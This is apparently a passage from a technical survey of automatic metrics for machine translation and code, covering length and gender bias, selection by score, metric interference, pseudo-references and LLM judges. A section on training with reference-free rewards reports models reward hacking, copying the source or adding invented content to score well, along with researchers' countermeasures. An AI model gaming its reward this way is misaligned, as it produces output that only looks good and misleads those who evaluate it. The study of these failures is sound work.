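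A reference reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. The versions of MetricX-24 that use a reference still gave lower scores to longer passages, but the decline was smaller, plausibly because a reference indicates how long a good translation should be. This bias matters less when a user compares translations of the same passage, which are about equally long, than when a publisher applies one score threshold to texts of different lengths.

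### Test sets designed to make scorers fail

Ordinary test sets contain few examples that expose any particular weakness in a scorer. The WMT conference therefore invites researchers to build *challenge sets*, collections of examples chosen to make scorers fail. Participants in the main task score the examples, and the researchers who built each set analyse the results. There were four challenge sets in 2025, and WMT ran the exercise again in 2026.

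CoDrift tests scorers on translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. A language model wrote several continuations for each source, varying in length and in how close they stayed to the topic. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores. For example, in "We don't speak Italian. The weather in Rome is lovely.", the second sentence is good English and close to the subject but has no basis in the source.

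A reference should help a scorer penalize drift, because the added text matches nothing in it. With the reference "We don't speak Italian.", the share of matching words and punctuation marks falls from five of five to five of twelve, which lowers BLEU. A trained scorer that takes the reference as input may be less sensitive to the added text, because its score doesn't have to depend on every word.

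GAMBIT+ tests scorers for gender bias. Its source texts, in English, Turkish or Finnish, mention a person's occupation but not the person's gender. Each has two translations that differ only in grammatical gender, such as the Spanish "El enfermero terminó el turno" and "La enfermera terminó el turno" for "The nurse finished the shift". The two are equally correct, so a fair scorer should rate them almost the same. Every scorer in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two. With more than 8,500 source texts for each of 33 language pairs, even tiny differences are significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance. Lavie and colleagues report average gaps, after normalisation, of over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but less than 4% for the COMET-poly scorers. RankedCOMET replaces raw COMET scores with their ranks, which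 can turn a small difference into a large one and may account for part of its gap.

Most scorers scored the masculine version higher overall, but for nurses, midwives and cleaners they often scored the feminine one higher. A single reference would make this problem worse, because the translator has to choose one gender and a metric that matches words then penalises the other. Two references, one for each gender, would remove that penalty, but not a preference the scorer has learned from its training data.

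SSA-MTE has about 12,800 human ratings of accuracy across eleven language pairs, each combining an African language with English, French or Portuguese. Most scorers had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with these ratings. For Portuguese–Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was only about 0.1. chrF, which compares the output with a reference, did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained scorer. Comparing with a reference is therefore a reasonable substitute for using a trained scorer in these languages, but the scores are still unreliable.

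*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested corner cases such as empty strings, text in the wrong language and mixtures of languages. Some scorers gave unexpected scores when the source or the translation was empty. The set has only 369 items, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. *In the Blind* found that a reference-free scorer selecting among candidates in several languages can pick one in the wrong language, so these failures also matter outside test sets. An empty translation is easy to catch with a reference or with a program that counts characters. A reference is less reliable for catching output in the wrong language, as the Serbian results showed.

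### Outputs that resemble the scorer's own

A scorer built on a language model may also give higher scores to text like that model's own output. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that reference-free scoring amounts to evaluating one text-generating model with another. When scores are based on probability, for example, the top-scoring translation is the one to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. A system with similar training data will produce similar sentences and get high scores. The paper concludes that such metrics are inherently biased towards similar models and can be biased against better outputs, including human ones. It recommends using them to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress.

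The evidence that prompted judges do the same in translation is indirect. The agreement between Gemma's and Gemini's error marks suggests that language models tend to judge in similar ways. FACET rates corrected machine translations above human ones, which fits a bias towards machine-like text but has other possible explanations.

UvA-MT comes closest to a direct test of self-preference, because it scored some of its own translations. If self-preference were the main cause of its poor system rankings, leaving out those translations should have improved the rankings. Lavie and colleagues' check without tuned systems probably excluded those translations, since it kept mainly general language models and public translation services, but accuracy fell from 0.466 to 0.374. So likelihood must have some other flaw as a score. A better test would have several judges rate their own and one another's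 translations, and compare each judge's ratings of its own output with human ratings of the same texts.

A human reference offers some protection against the bias because no model wrote it, but a machine-written reference can reintroduce the bias. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many of the pseudo-references for the 2026 evaluation, so translations by related models may match them more closely than equally good translations by others.

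## Selecting, training and accepting by score

Test sets measure how well a scorer ranks existing translations. Developers also use the scores to choose among candidate translations, train models to write translations that score well, and decide which translations to publish without review. All three uses favour translations with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake.

Suppose ten candidate translations all deserve 80 out of 100, and the scorer's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 88 on average. A developer who keeps the top candidate seems to gain 8 points, although all ten are equally good. Real scorers also make systematic errors, and a search for the highest score tends to find outputs that those errors favor.

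### Picking the best of several candidates

A translation model can write many versions of the same sentence if it samples words at random according to their probabilities. In *reranking*, a reference-free scorer rates each version and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding compares the versions with one another instead:

ŷ = argmax over y in C of (1/(N − 1)) Σ u(y, y′)

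C is the set of N candidates, the sum runs over every candidate y′ other than y, and u(y, y′) is the score that a reference-based metric gives y when y′ is used as a pseudo-reference.

Suppose the candidate translations of "Non parliamo italiano" are "We don't speak Italian.", "We do not speak Italian." and "I don't speak Spanish!", and u is the F1 of shared words and punctuation marks. The first and second candidates score 0.73 against each other, the first and third 0.40, and the second and third 0.18. Their average scores are 0.56, 0.45 and 0.29, so the program keeps the first candidate. If most of the candidates had contained "Spanish", it would probably have kept one of those. Consensus can also select among sampled programs, which agree when they give the same results on the same inputs.

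MBR with a learned metric usually produces translations that people prefer to those from *greedy decoding*, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Selecting by a single reference-free score is riskier. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), human raters scored translations selected by a reference-free version of MetricX below the greedy ones, although six automatic scorers, including several from the COMET family, scored them higher. MBR with a combination of metrics improved on both greedy decoding and selection by a single metric, probably because a translation that one metric overrates must also score well on the others to be selected.

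This disagreement matters when developers want to know how much they have gained. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that learned metrics generally agreed less with human judgement once a system had used them to select its output. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this *metric interference* and measure how far it spreads. They had a 7-billion-parameter translation model write 20 English–Chinese candidates per source, then selected among them in several ways. BLEURT, like COMET, is a learned metric that uses a reference.

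| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Each metric's score rose when that metric was used for selection. CometKiwi also rose when COMET or BLEURT was used, so a second learned metric is not an independent check on selection by the first. In these two cases, chrF and BLEU fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that the translations got worse, since a freer translation can be better and still overlap less with the reference. But a gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, and Pombal and colleagues consider that figure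 too high here.

For most sentences, the metrics still agreed on whether the selected translation was better. The average shifted because COMET rose while chrF didn't on about a third of sentences. The proposed correction, MintAdjust, learns how COMET relates to the other metrics from translations by systems that didn't select by COMET. It then uses those other metrics to predict a COMET score for the affected system, replacing the inflated one. On the 2024 test data, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics in most language pairs, and it needed no human ratings.

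### Wrong-language output in the 2026 references

The pseudo-references for the 2026 evaluation are a large test of selection by score. *In the Blind* describes how 26 combinations of model and prompt supplied candidate translations for 3,277 documents. The team's first selector ranked each document's candidates by MetricX-24 and by CometKiwi, and kept the one with the best average rank. A language identification program flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, but nine of these were Indonesian texts that it had mistaken for Malay, which left 145 in the wrong language.

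Most of the errors were in three target languages. Out of 198 documents per language, 63 meant to be in Belarusian came out in Ukrainian or Russian, while 54 meant to be in Kazakh and 14 meant to be in Armenian came out in other languages, almost always Russian. Kazakh is a Turkic language unrelated to Russian, and Armenian has its own alphabet, so similarity between languages doesn't fully explain the errors. The more likely reason is that CometKiwi and MetricX-24 receive only the source and the output, not the name of the requested language, so they can give a good Russian translation a high score even when the customer wanted Kazakh.

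The team tried two remedies that didn't fully work. An MBR step took the three best candidates and scored each against the other two. This reduced the number of flagged documents from 154 to 87, but couldn't remove them all because several candidates in the same wrong language score well against one another. Having GPT-5.5 correct the selected translations reduced the number to 19, of which 18 were Indonesian false alarms. However, GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents to repair fewer than 5%.

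The remedy that worked was a penalty at the moment of selection. The final selector used MetricX-24 alone to choose and put its scores on a common scale for each document:

F = (x − μ) / σ − λp

Here x is the candidate's MetricX score with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the document's candidates. If the identified language is wrong, p is the program's confidence in it, and otherwise the penalty is zero. The team set λ to 3.

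One document was a passage of film dialogue to translate into Kazakh. The best MetricX score, 1.65, went to a Russian translation, while the best Kazakh one scored 2.58. With μ = −8.42 and σ = 8.21, these scores normalize to 0.82 and 0.71, so the Russian translation wins without a penalty. The program identified it as Russian with full confidence, so the penalty lowered its score to −2.18 and the Kazakh translation won. The Russian text also had the best CometKiwi and xCOMET scores, so no other weighting of the three scorers would have made the Kazakh translation win without the penalty.

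Across all documents, selecting by MetricX without the penalty picked 162 texts in the wrong language. That number fell to 18 with a λ of 0.5, to 5 with a λ of 2, and to zero with a λ of 3. The penalty hardly changed the average MetricX score, because the Russian and Ukrainian texts had scored only slightly better than the alternatives. However, it also lowers the scores of correct Indonesian translations that the program misidentifies as Malay.

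Amrhein and Sennrich found similar failures in 2022 when they used MBR decoding to search for COMET's weaknesses. With a large enough pool of candidates, MBR decoding selected untranslated copies of the source and translations with altered numbers. The 2026 team ran into the same kind of problem while trying to find good translations.

### How good the selected translations were

Removing translations in the wrong language didn't make the scorers good at choosing among the rest. The team tested them on 25,824 translations with human scores from seven language pairs in the 2025 evaluation. The system-level column gives Kendall's tau between each scorer's ranking of 37 systems and the human ranking, averaged over the language pairs.

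| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy on segments | Agreement on systems (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 58.3% | 0.29 |
| CometKiwi | 56.6% | 0.17 |
| xCOMET | 55.9% | 0.12 |

Given two candidates, MetricX-24 would pick the better one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The team therefore stopped averaging ranks and chose by MetricX alone, using xCOMET's error marks only to break near-ties.

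The 2026 human ratings, which covered 7,666 segments of the selected translations, showed how much the remaining errors lowered quality. Translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 81.4 on the ESA scale, about as high as the strongest systems, while those by open-weight models averaged 65.2, 14 to 17 points behind the strongest systems. The texts translated by open-weight models weren't harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored 82.5 on them and 82.8 on the others. For spoken material, the open-weight translations were about 24 points behind.

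The scorer caused much of the loss. Averaged over all its candidates, TranslateGemma, an open-weight translation model, had the best (lowest) MetricX score of the seven models, at 4.63 against 5.06 for GPT-5.5 and 5.11 for Gemini. But human raters gave an average of only 54.1 to the documents where the selector kept TranslateGemma's output, against 79.0 where it kept GPT-5.5's and 80.9 where it kept Gemini's. *In the Blind* warns that developers may have tuned candidate systems on the same family of metrics that the selector uses, which would explain the mismatch, but it doesn't test this. It estimates that always keeping a GPT-5.5 or Gemini candidate would have raised the average rating from 75.9 to about 81.3.

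The selected texts nevertheless worked well as references. The team ranked the competing systems by chrF against these references and compared the result with the human ranking. On 1,363 segments that also have a human translation written from scratch, Kendall's tau was 0.83 with the machine references and 0.82 with the human ones. Errors in individual references matter less for ranking systems, because they affect all the competing systems and partly cancel over many segments.

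The near-tie comes from only six language pairs, and Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian aren't among them. Over all 16 pairs, tau was 0.63, with no human reference to compare against. The references were also biased towards GPT-5.5, which wrote 23% of them and had the highest chrF of any system but placed only eighth with human raters. A metric other than chrF might show more or less of this bias.

### Training on the scores

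The mildest way to train on scores is to filter the training data. Pombal and colleagues took 10 million pairs of sentences, kept the 80,000 that a scorer rated highest, and trained a small Gemma model on them. The model trained on the pairs CometKiwi rated highest did better on every metric than one trained on 80,000 random pairs, with chrF rising from 24.4 to 26.6. This is good evidence of a real gain. It is harder to say which filter was best, because CometKiwi and MetricX each gave better scores to the model trained on the pairs it had selected.

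*Reinforcement learning* trains the model directly on the score. The model translates a sentence several times, a scorer gives each version a *reward*, and training raises the probability of versions with above-average rewards. According to *RIVAL* (2025), early work on translation used BLEU as the reward, which requires a reference for every training sentence. With a reference-free scorer, a developer can train on any text in the source language. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to exploit faults in the scorer instead of translating better. In 2024, He and colleagues used quality estimation as the reward and added simple rules to penalise output that exploited it.

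Selecting by score can only pick out faults that already occur among the candidates, but training on scores makes them more common. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on scores from leading reference-free scorers began to repeat the source sentence in some languages, since a copied source can get an almost perfect score. In another example, an English sentence was to be translated into Chinese. MetricX-24, where 0 is the best score, gave −2.91 to the model's Chinese output, −2.36 to a Korean translation and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented addition. The comparison is imperfect because the model's Chinese output contained the whole translation twice. Even so, a reward that scores invented content highest trains the model to produce it.

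Their training method, WALAR, uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes eight translations of each sentence, and the method computes an *advantage* for each:

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Only the order and spacing of the eight rewards matter. If seven translations are correct and score −3, and one is in the wrong language and scores −2, that one gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the correct ones about −0.4 each. Training then makes output in the wrong language more likely.

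To prevent this, Liu and colleagues replaced the raw score with this reward:

- −25, the worst possible MetricX score, if a language identification program finds the wrong language;
- otherwise the MetricX score, which lies between −25 and 0, plus 20 times a word-alignment score.

The word-alignment score measures whether the translation covers the source without adding to it. A network turns each word into a vector, and a program pairs source and output words that match in both directions. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of output words, recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of source words, and the score is their F1. For example, suppose "Non parliamo italiano." is translated as "We don't speak Italian.", and full stops count as words. If the program finds four pairs, precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4 and F1 is 0.89. Adding the sentence "The weather in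 Rome is lovely." lowers precision to 4/12 and F1 to 0.5. The reward falls by almost 8 points, which is more than the penalty for a major error under MQM.

The language check also needed extra work. The alignment score favours words copied from the source, which pushes the model towards mixing languages, and the language identifier often missed such mixtures. The researchers therefore first use a second program to find and mask foreign-language passages. Neither the alignment score nor the language check is likely to catch "Spanish" in place of "Italian", since the two words are close in meaning and the output is in the right language. Catching that error still depends on MetricX.

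WALAR raised the scores of LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, across 1,414 language directions. All the automatic scorers in this test used human references, and the neural ones gave the minimum score to output in the wrong language.

| Training of LLaMAX3 | BLEU on word pieces | MetricX-24 | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.27 | −7.42 | 57.25 |
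| Ordinary training on the best of 32 candidates by the WALAR reward | 18.82 | −6.70 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning with WALAR | 19.49 | −5.40 | 67.03 |

The MetricX gain is weak evidence of improvement, because the same metric supplied the reward. BLEU and Gemini scores, which weren't used in training, also rose. Ordinary training on selected candidates gave about 70% of the BLEU gain, so most of that gain came from choosing good examples. The results also vary by model. Qwen3-8B's BLEU score rose only from 13.75 to 14.25 after the same training.

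*PEGRL* (2026) trains a model to translate a sentence and then revise its own translation, and a reference-free scorer rates the revision. The model could learn to leave everything unchanged, so it gets no reward for an unchanged translation that scores below 0.95. A separate penalty discourages excessively long output. The safeguards in these methods only block faults that somebody has already noticed, so developers still need human ratings to discover new faults.

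### Measuring progress with a score that systems optimise

Such faults are hard to avoid because a reference-free metric is in effect a translation model, as Deutsch and colleagues argue. Both assign a score to every possible output for a source. Some output must get the metric's best score, and developers can search for it at test time because the metric needs no reference. A system that keeps improving its score therefore approaches that output, which may not be a good translation.

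The researchers tested this on data from 2019. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model, so using that model to translate directly finds an output with nearly the highest possible score. One German sentence describes a man who isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. *Kater* also means tomcat, and the model produced a translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, higher than the human reference, which mentions a hangover and scored −1.6.

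One team used COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, to rerank the output of an ordinary translation system. On German–English, this raised the COMET-QE score to 0.478, while the best system in the competition scored 0.347. The reranked outputs were often only average or worse on reference-based metrics, but this is indirect evidence of their quality because the team had no human ratings of them.

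A reference-based metric also has a best possible output, but that is the reference itself, which is normally a good translation and isn't available at test time. COMET-QE seemed less biased against human translations than Prism-src, plausibly because its training data include human ratings of human translations. So the argument shows that a high score stops indicating quality once developers search for it, not that every reference-free scorer prefers bad output. How quickly the score stops indicating quality depends on how reliable the scorer is among high-scoring translations, and the 2026 pseudo-references suggest that current scorers are unreliable in that range.

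Some systems in the 2025 evaluation had used automatic metrics in training or selection. Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level comparison with only general language models and public translation services, which are unlikely to have done so. If tuning to a metric makes it less reliable, its agreement with human ratings should rise when the tuned systems are removed. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25 without a reference. It fell from 0.849 to 0.840 for GPT-4.1, which also works without a reference, and didn't change for BLEU.

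These results support the warning about optimised scores but not a simple division between metrics with and without references. COMET-22 was among the most affected metrics even though it uses a reference, and GPT-4.1 was hardly affected even though it uses none. The affected metrics are ones that developers are likely to tune on. The comparison can't prove that tuning was the cause, because the spread in quality among the remaining systems may also differ from that among the others.

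The language models' advantage may not last. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) report in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some teams had used the GEMBA prompt itself as a training reward. Their automatic ranking, which combined two GEMBA judges with MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi, influenced which systems human annotators rated. The organisers typically chose 18 systems per language pair, beginning with the eight highest-ranked small open systems. The automatic rank was final for every system left out.

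The scorers sometimes disagreed strongly about the same system. For English–Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi all scored the smaller system higher, while GPT-4.1 as a judge gave it 75.0 and Gemini 84.5. Either tuning on the trained metrics or a preference for standard Arabic over the Egyptian dialect would produce this pattern, and the scores alone don't show the cause.

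### Accepting translations without review

A publisher who skips human review must decide whether to accept each translation without another version to compare it with. The WMT (2026) task on error-free segments tests this decision and forbids references. A segment counts as error-free if its human ESA score is at least 85 and the annotator marked no errors in it. Errors include problems of style and register, and failures to follow the instructions that came with the text.

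The measure is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It uses the number of error-free segments the scorer accepts (TP), the faulty ones it accepts (FP), the faulty ones it rejects (TN) and the error-free ones it rejects (FN):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth. Suppose 300 of 1,000 segments are error-free, and a scorer accepts 80% of these and 20% of the faulty ones. It accepts 240 good segments and 140 faulty ones, so its precision is only 63% and its MCC is 0.57. Rejecting every segment would be right 70% of the time but useless, and its MCC would be 0, the same as for random decisions.

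The first row of the table gives this example. The second makes the scorer stricter, and the third makes error-free segments rarer.

| Error-free segments per 1,000 | Good ones accepted | Faulty ones accepted | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 (80%) | 140 (20%) | 63% | 0.57 |
| 300 | 150 (50%) | 35 (5%) | 81% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 80 (80%) | 180 (20%) | 31% | 0.41 |

The stricter scorer has the lower MCC, but a publisher of medical leaflets would prefer it because it lets through 35 faulty segments instead of 140. The MCC is useful for comparing scorers in a competition, but it doesn't account for the harm a published error can do. The last row shows that a scorer that works for easy texts can fail on hard ones even if its error rates stay the same.

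### Choosing the threshold

Most scorers output a number, so someone must decide how high it has to be. This is hard even for people. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, two professionals' scores differed by 17 points on average. One could easily give a translation 90 and another 75, so no scorer can match such labels perfectly.

Garland and Berger's development data used the older ESA protocol, but the 2026 ratings used contrastive ESA, so the ideal threshold for the old ratings could be slightly wrong for the new ones. They therefore plotted the MCC at every threshold and looked for a broad plateau instead of the highest peak. Suppose one prompt reaches an MCC of 0.60 at a threshold of 88 but drops to 0.40 at 84, while another stays near 0.55 from 80 to 92. The first has the higher peak on the development data, but the second is safer if the human scale shifts by a few points.

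Thresholds don't carry over between languages either. *In the Blind* gives MetricX-24 scores for the translations that human annotators rated highest in 2025. The best Czech–German translations averaged 98.7 on the ESA scale and 3.98 on MetricX, where lower is better. The best English–Japanese translations were rated almost as high, at 98.4, but averaged 6.11 on MetricX. A limit of 5 would accept a typical translation in the first group and reject a typical one in the second.

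The problem is larger for rare languages. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) ran nine reference-free scorers on professional translations of the same sentences in 41,412 language directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the translations averaged 0.62 with MetricX-24, the highest of the nine, and 0.33 with CometKiwi, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the average professional translation with either scorer. The researchers recommend choosing the scorer and threshold separately for each direction. But they tested only good translations, so a scorer that gave everything a 1 would rank first. Choosing a usable threshold also requires examples of bad translations.

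When a scorer lists errors, the natural threshold for acceptance is zero. FACET, the judge from Kim and colleagues, accepts a segment if no error remains after it merges the lists from its three prompts. A single false alarm then rejects a good translation, so the rule suits only scorers that rarely mark errors that aren't there. It doesn't suit xCOMET, which marked 6.77 errors per paragraph in the best 2025 translations, while a human annotator marked 0.72.

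### Catching the worst translations

A less ambitious use of a threshold is to stop catastrophic translations, which Lavie and colleagues define as those with a human score below 10. This should be easier than finding flawless ones, because the groups to be separated are further apart. But the systems that produced output in the wrong language, dialect or script in 2025 had passed the automatic ranking that decided which systems annotators would rate.

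As the Egyptian Arabic results showed, a scorer can get a high F1 just by flagging everything. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The organisers chose the best threshold for each scorer, so no scorer could fall below that value. The lowest F1 on English–Serbian was 7%, so no more than about 4% of those translations were catastrophic, which makes GPT-4.1's F1 of 74% a strong result.

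No scorer was reliable across languages. GPT-4.1 fell to 39% for Bhojpuri, while one of the COMET-poly scorers reached 67% for Bhojpuri but only 33% for Serbian. The output-only sentinel reached 54% for Bhojpuri, compared with 45% for MetricX-25 without a reference, so the output alone contains much of the evidence for these failures. For English–Russian, the second annotator reached only 13%, so the two annotators rarely agreed on which translations were catastrophic, and F1 is a poor measure of a scorer there.

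A separate language check would have caught the Serbian translations in Latin script by testing for Cyrillic letters, but distinguishing Egyptian Arabic from Modern Standard Arabic is harder.

A check of this kind tested document structure for the 2026 references. Of the 3,277 documents, 1,191 contained web markup or structured data, and a valid translation had to keep the same number of elements. Only 62.6% of the candidates for these documents passed. The quality scorers could not detect the failures because the team removed the markup before scoring.

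## Judging code from its text

Partial credit makes less sense for a program than for a translation, because one wrong character can make the program useless. Correct programs for the same task can also look completely different, because there are many ways to compute the same result.

Both facts make it risky to score a program by its similarity to a reference solution. Suppose the reference for the median task is this function:

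```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return (xs[(len(xs) - 1) // 2] + xs[len(xs) // 2]) / 2
```

It averages the elements at two positions, which are the two middle positions if the list has even length and the same position if the length is odd. The table gives the BLEU scores of three other versions, with every name, number and symbol counted as a word.

| Version | BLEU | Behaviour |
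|---|---|---|
| The reference with `- 1` changed to `+ 1` | 93 | Wrong result or crash for every list of distinct numbers |
| The faulty function that returns `xs[len(xs) // 2]` | 41 | Right for odd lengths, generally wrong for even ones |
| A call to Python's own `statistics.median` | 3 | Right |

BLEU ranks the three versions in the reverse of the correct order. Running them would show the correct order, but many tasks have no test suite, good tests take skill to write, and untrusted code needs an isolated environment. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to judge a program from its text.

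### Similarity metrics for code

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted BLEU to programs by combining four scores:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
- BLEU_weight counts only single words and gives the language's keywords, such as `return` and `int`, five times the weight of other words.
- Match_ast compares syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output, ignoring the names of variables and functions.
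- Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variables each variable gets its value from. The metric first renames the variables in order of appearance, so different names cost nothing.

Data flow can catch errors that the other parts of CodeBLEU don't. In one example, a function computes an average but returns the variable x instead of y. BLEU is 95 and the syntax trees match completely, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from the wrong variable. Data flow doesn't detect the changed sign in the median function, because the variables still depend on one another in the same way. The syntax trees should match too, since they don't include the sign. With equal weights, CodeBLEU would therefore be about 98, higher than BLEU.

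The original evidence for CodeBLEU was that it correlated more closely with programmers' ratings than BLEU did. The correlation was 0.977 for CodeBLEU and 0.967 for BLEU on writing Java from a description, and 0.970 and 0.940 on translating Java into C#. Each correlation covers only four systems, so it is weak evidence of how well CodeBLEU scores single programs.

CodeBERTScore, from Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, applies the idea of BERTScore to code. A network trained on programs in the relevant language encodes the task description together with the output, and then the description together with the reference. The metric then drops the description and most punctuation and computes precision P and recall R from token similarities, as BERTScore does. For agreement with test results, the researchers combine them as

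F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R),

which gives recall much more weight. If P is 0.9 and R is 0.6, F₃ is 0.62, while the usual F1 is 0.72. An output that lacks part of the reference therefore loses more than one with extra code.

Tong and Zhang (2024) show in *CodeJudge* how such metrics fail on one small task, sorting the letters within each word of a sentence. They compared several programs with the same reference.

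| Program | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CodeBERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the reference, but crashes because it doesn't join the sorted letters | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Correct, but written with an explicit loop | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Empty function | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

CodeBERTScore gives its highest score to the program that crashes and scores the correct program and the empty one almost the same. Similarity between individual tokens is evidently a weak indicator of what the whole program does.

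Larger evaluations gave similar results. HumanEval has 164 introductory programming tasks with tests, originally in Python and since translated into other languages. APPS contains competition problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical tasks that call functions from many libraries. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and the test results. METEOR, an older translation metric, matches single words and takes their order into account.

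| Metric | HumanEval, four languages (Zhou and colleagues) | APPS (Tong and Zhang) | BigCodeBench (Tong and Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| CodeBERTScore (F₃) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

CodeBERTScore is level with METEOR on the easy tasks, and none of the four metrics is much use on the competition problems.

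### Prompting a model to grade a program

A judge that reads the task and the program doesn't penalise a solution for being unusual. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) gives GPT-3.5 the task, the program and a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means the program fails every possible test and 4 means it passes them all. The prompt lists three steps: identify what the task requires, check whether the program covers it, and assign a score. It also includes a warning that a program's length doesn't determine its correctness.

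On HumanEval programs in four languages, ICE-Score ranked programs for the same task with an average tau of 0.336 without a reference solution and 0.330 with one. The best similarity metric, CodeBLEU, reached 0.253. The reference mattered more when Zhuo pooled the programs for all tasks. ICE-Score then reached 0.313 without it and 0.409 with it, while METEOR, a word-matching metric, reached 0.309. So without a reference, ICE-Score was hardly better than word matching at judging which of two programs for different tasks was more likely to work.

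CodeJudge first has the model list the task's requirements, examine the program's logic and report any requirement that the program doesn't meet. In a second call, the model reads this analysis and decides whether the program is correct. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CodeJudge, ICE-Score and a prompt that simply asks for a verdict, all using GPT-3.5. For ICE-Score, only a score of 4 counts as "correct".

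| Method | HumanEval, no reference | With reference | APPS, no reference | With reference | BigCodeBench, no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 65.2 | 76.0 | 40.3 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 65.8 |
| ICE-Score | 62.5 | 70.9 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| CodeJudge | 73.1 | 80.6 | 57.0 | 68.3 | 54.6 | 74.6 |

Analysing first and providing a reference each helped in every column. On BigCodeBench, the reference added 20 points to CodeJudge's accuracy. References help much more here than in translation, plausibly because a correct program shows the judge how to solve a task it may not be able to solve alone. A stronger model needs that help less on easy tasks. On HumanEval, a reference raised CodeJudge's tau from 0.619 to 0.681 with Llama 3 70B and from 0.502 to 0.612 with GPT-3.5. But on the competition problems, it raised Llama's tau from 0.153 to 0.391.

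Tong and Zhang also read 600 wrong verdicts, many of them on competition problems. In 53% of the verdicts, the model had misunderstood what the program did, and in 26% it had misread the task. In the remaining 21%, it rejected programs for not handling errors that the task never mentioned, such as invalid input. A judge that makes this last mistake might reject the correct median function because it crashes on an empty list, even if the task promises a non-empty one.

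### Usefulness as a graded target

Partial credit makes sense for users who want to know how much work a program needs. CoNaLa is a collection of short Python tasks from Stack Overflow, with programs that experienced developers rated for usefulness from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem).

For this target, CodeJudge replaces the verdict with a list of errors. The model chooses from eight types, and a program adds up penalties by severity:

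- Negligible problems are an alternative method, a missing import, missing error handling and inefficient code.
- Failing to handle edge cases is a small error.
- A logic error is a major one.
- Undefined names and incomplete code are fatal.

These severities measure how much work a fix takes, not whether the code is correct. A call to `statistics.median` without importing the library fails every test but counts as negligible because the fix takes one line. Judges may also classify the same fault differently. The faulty median function fails on half of all possible input lengths, which one judge could call a missed edge case and another a logic error.

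On CoNaLa, giving CodeJudge a reference solution made its scores worse. Tau fell from 0.538 to 0.457 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and from 0.628 to 0.572 with Llama 3 70B. Tong and Zhang suspect that the judge focuses on differences between the two programs instead of whether they achieve the same thing. The references may also be imperfect, since Zhuo reports that developers rated their usefulness at only 3.4 out of 4 on average.

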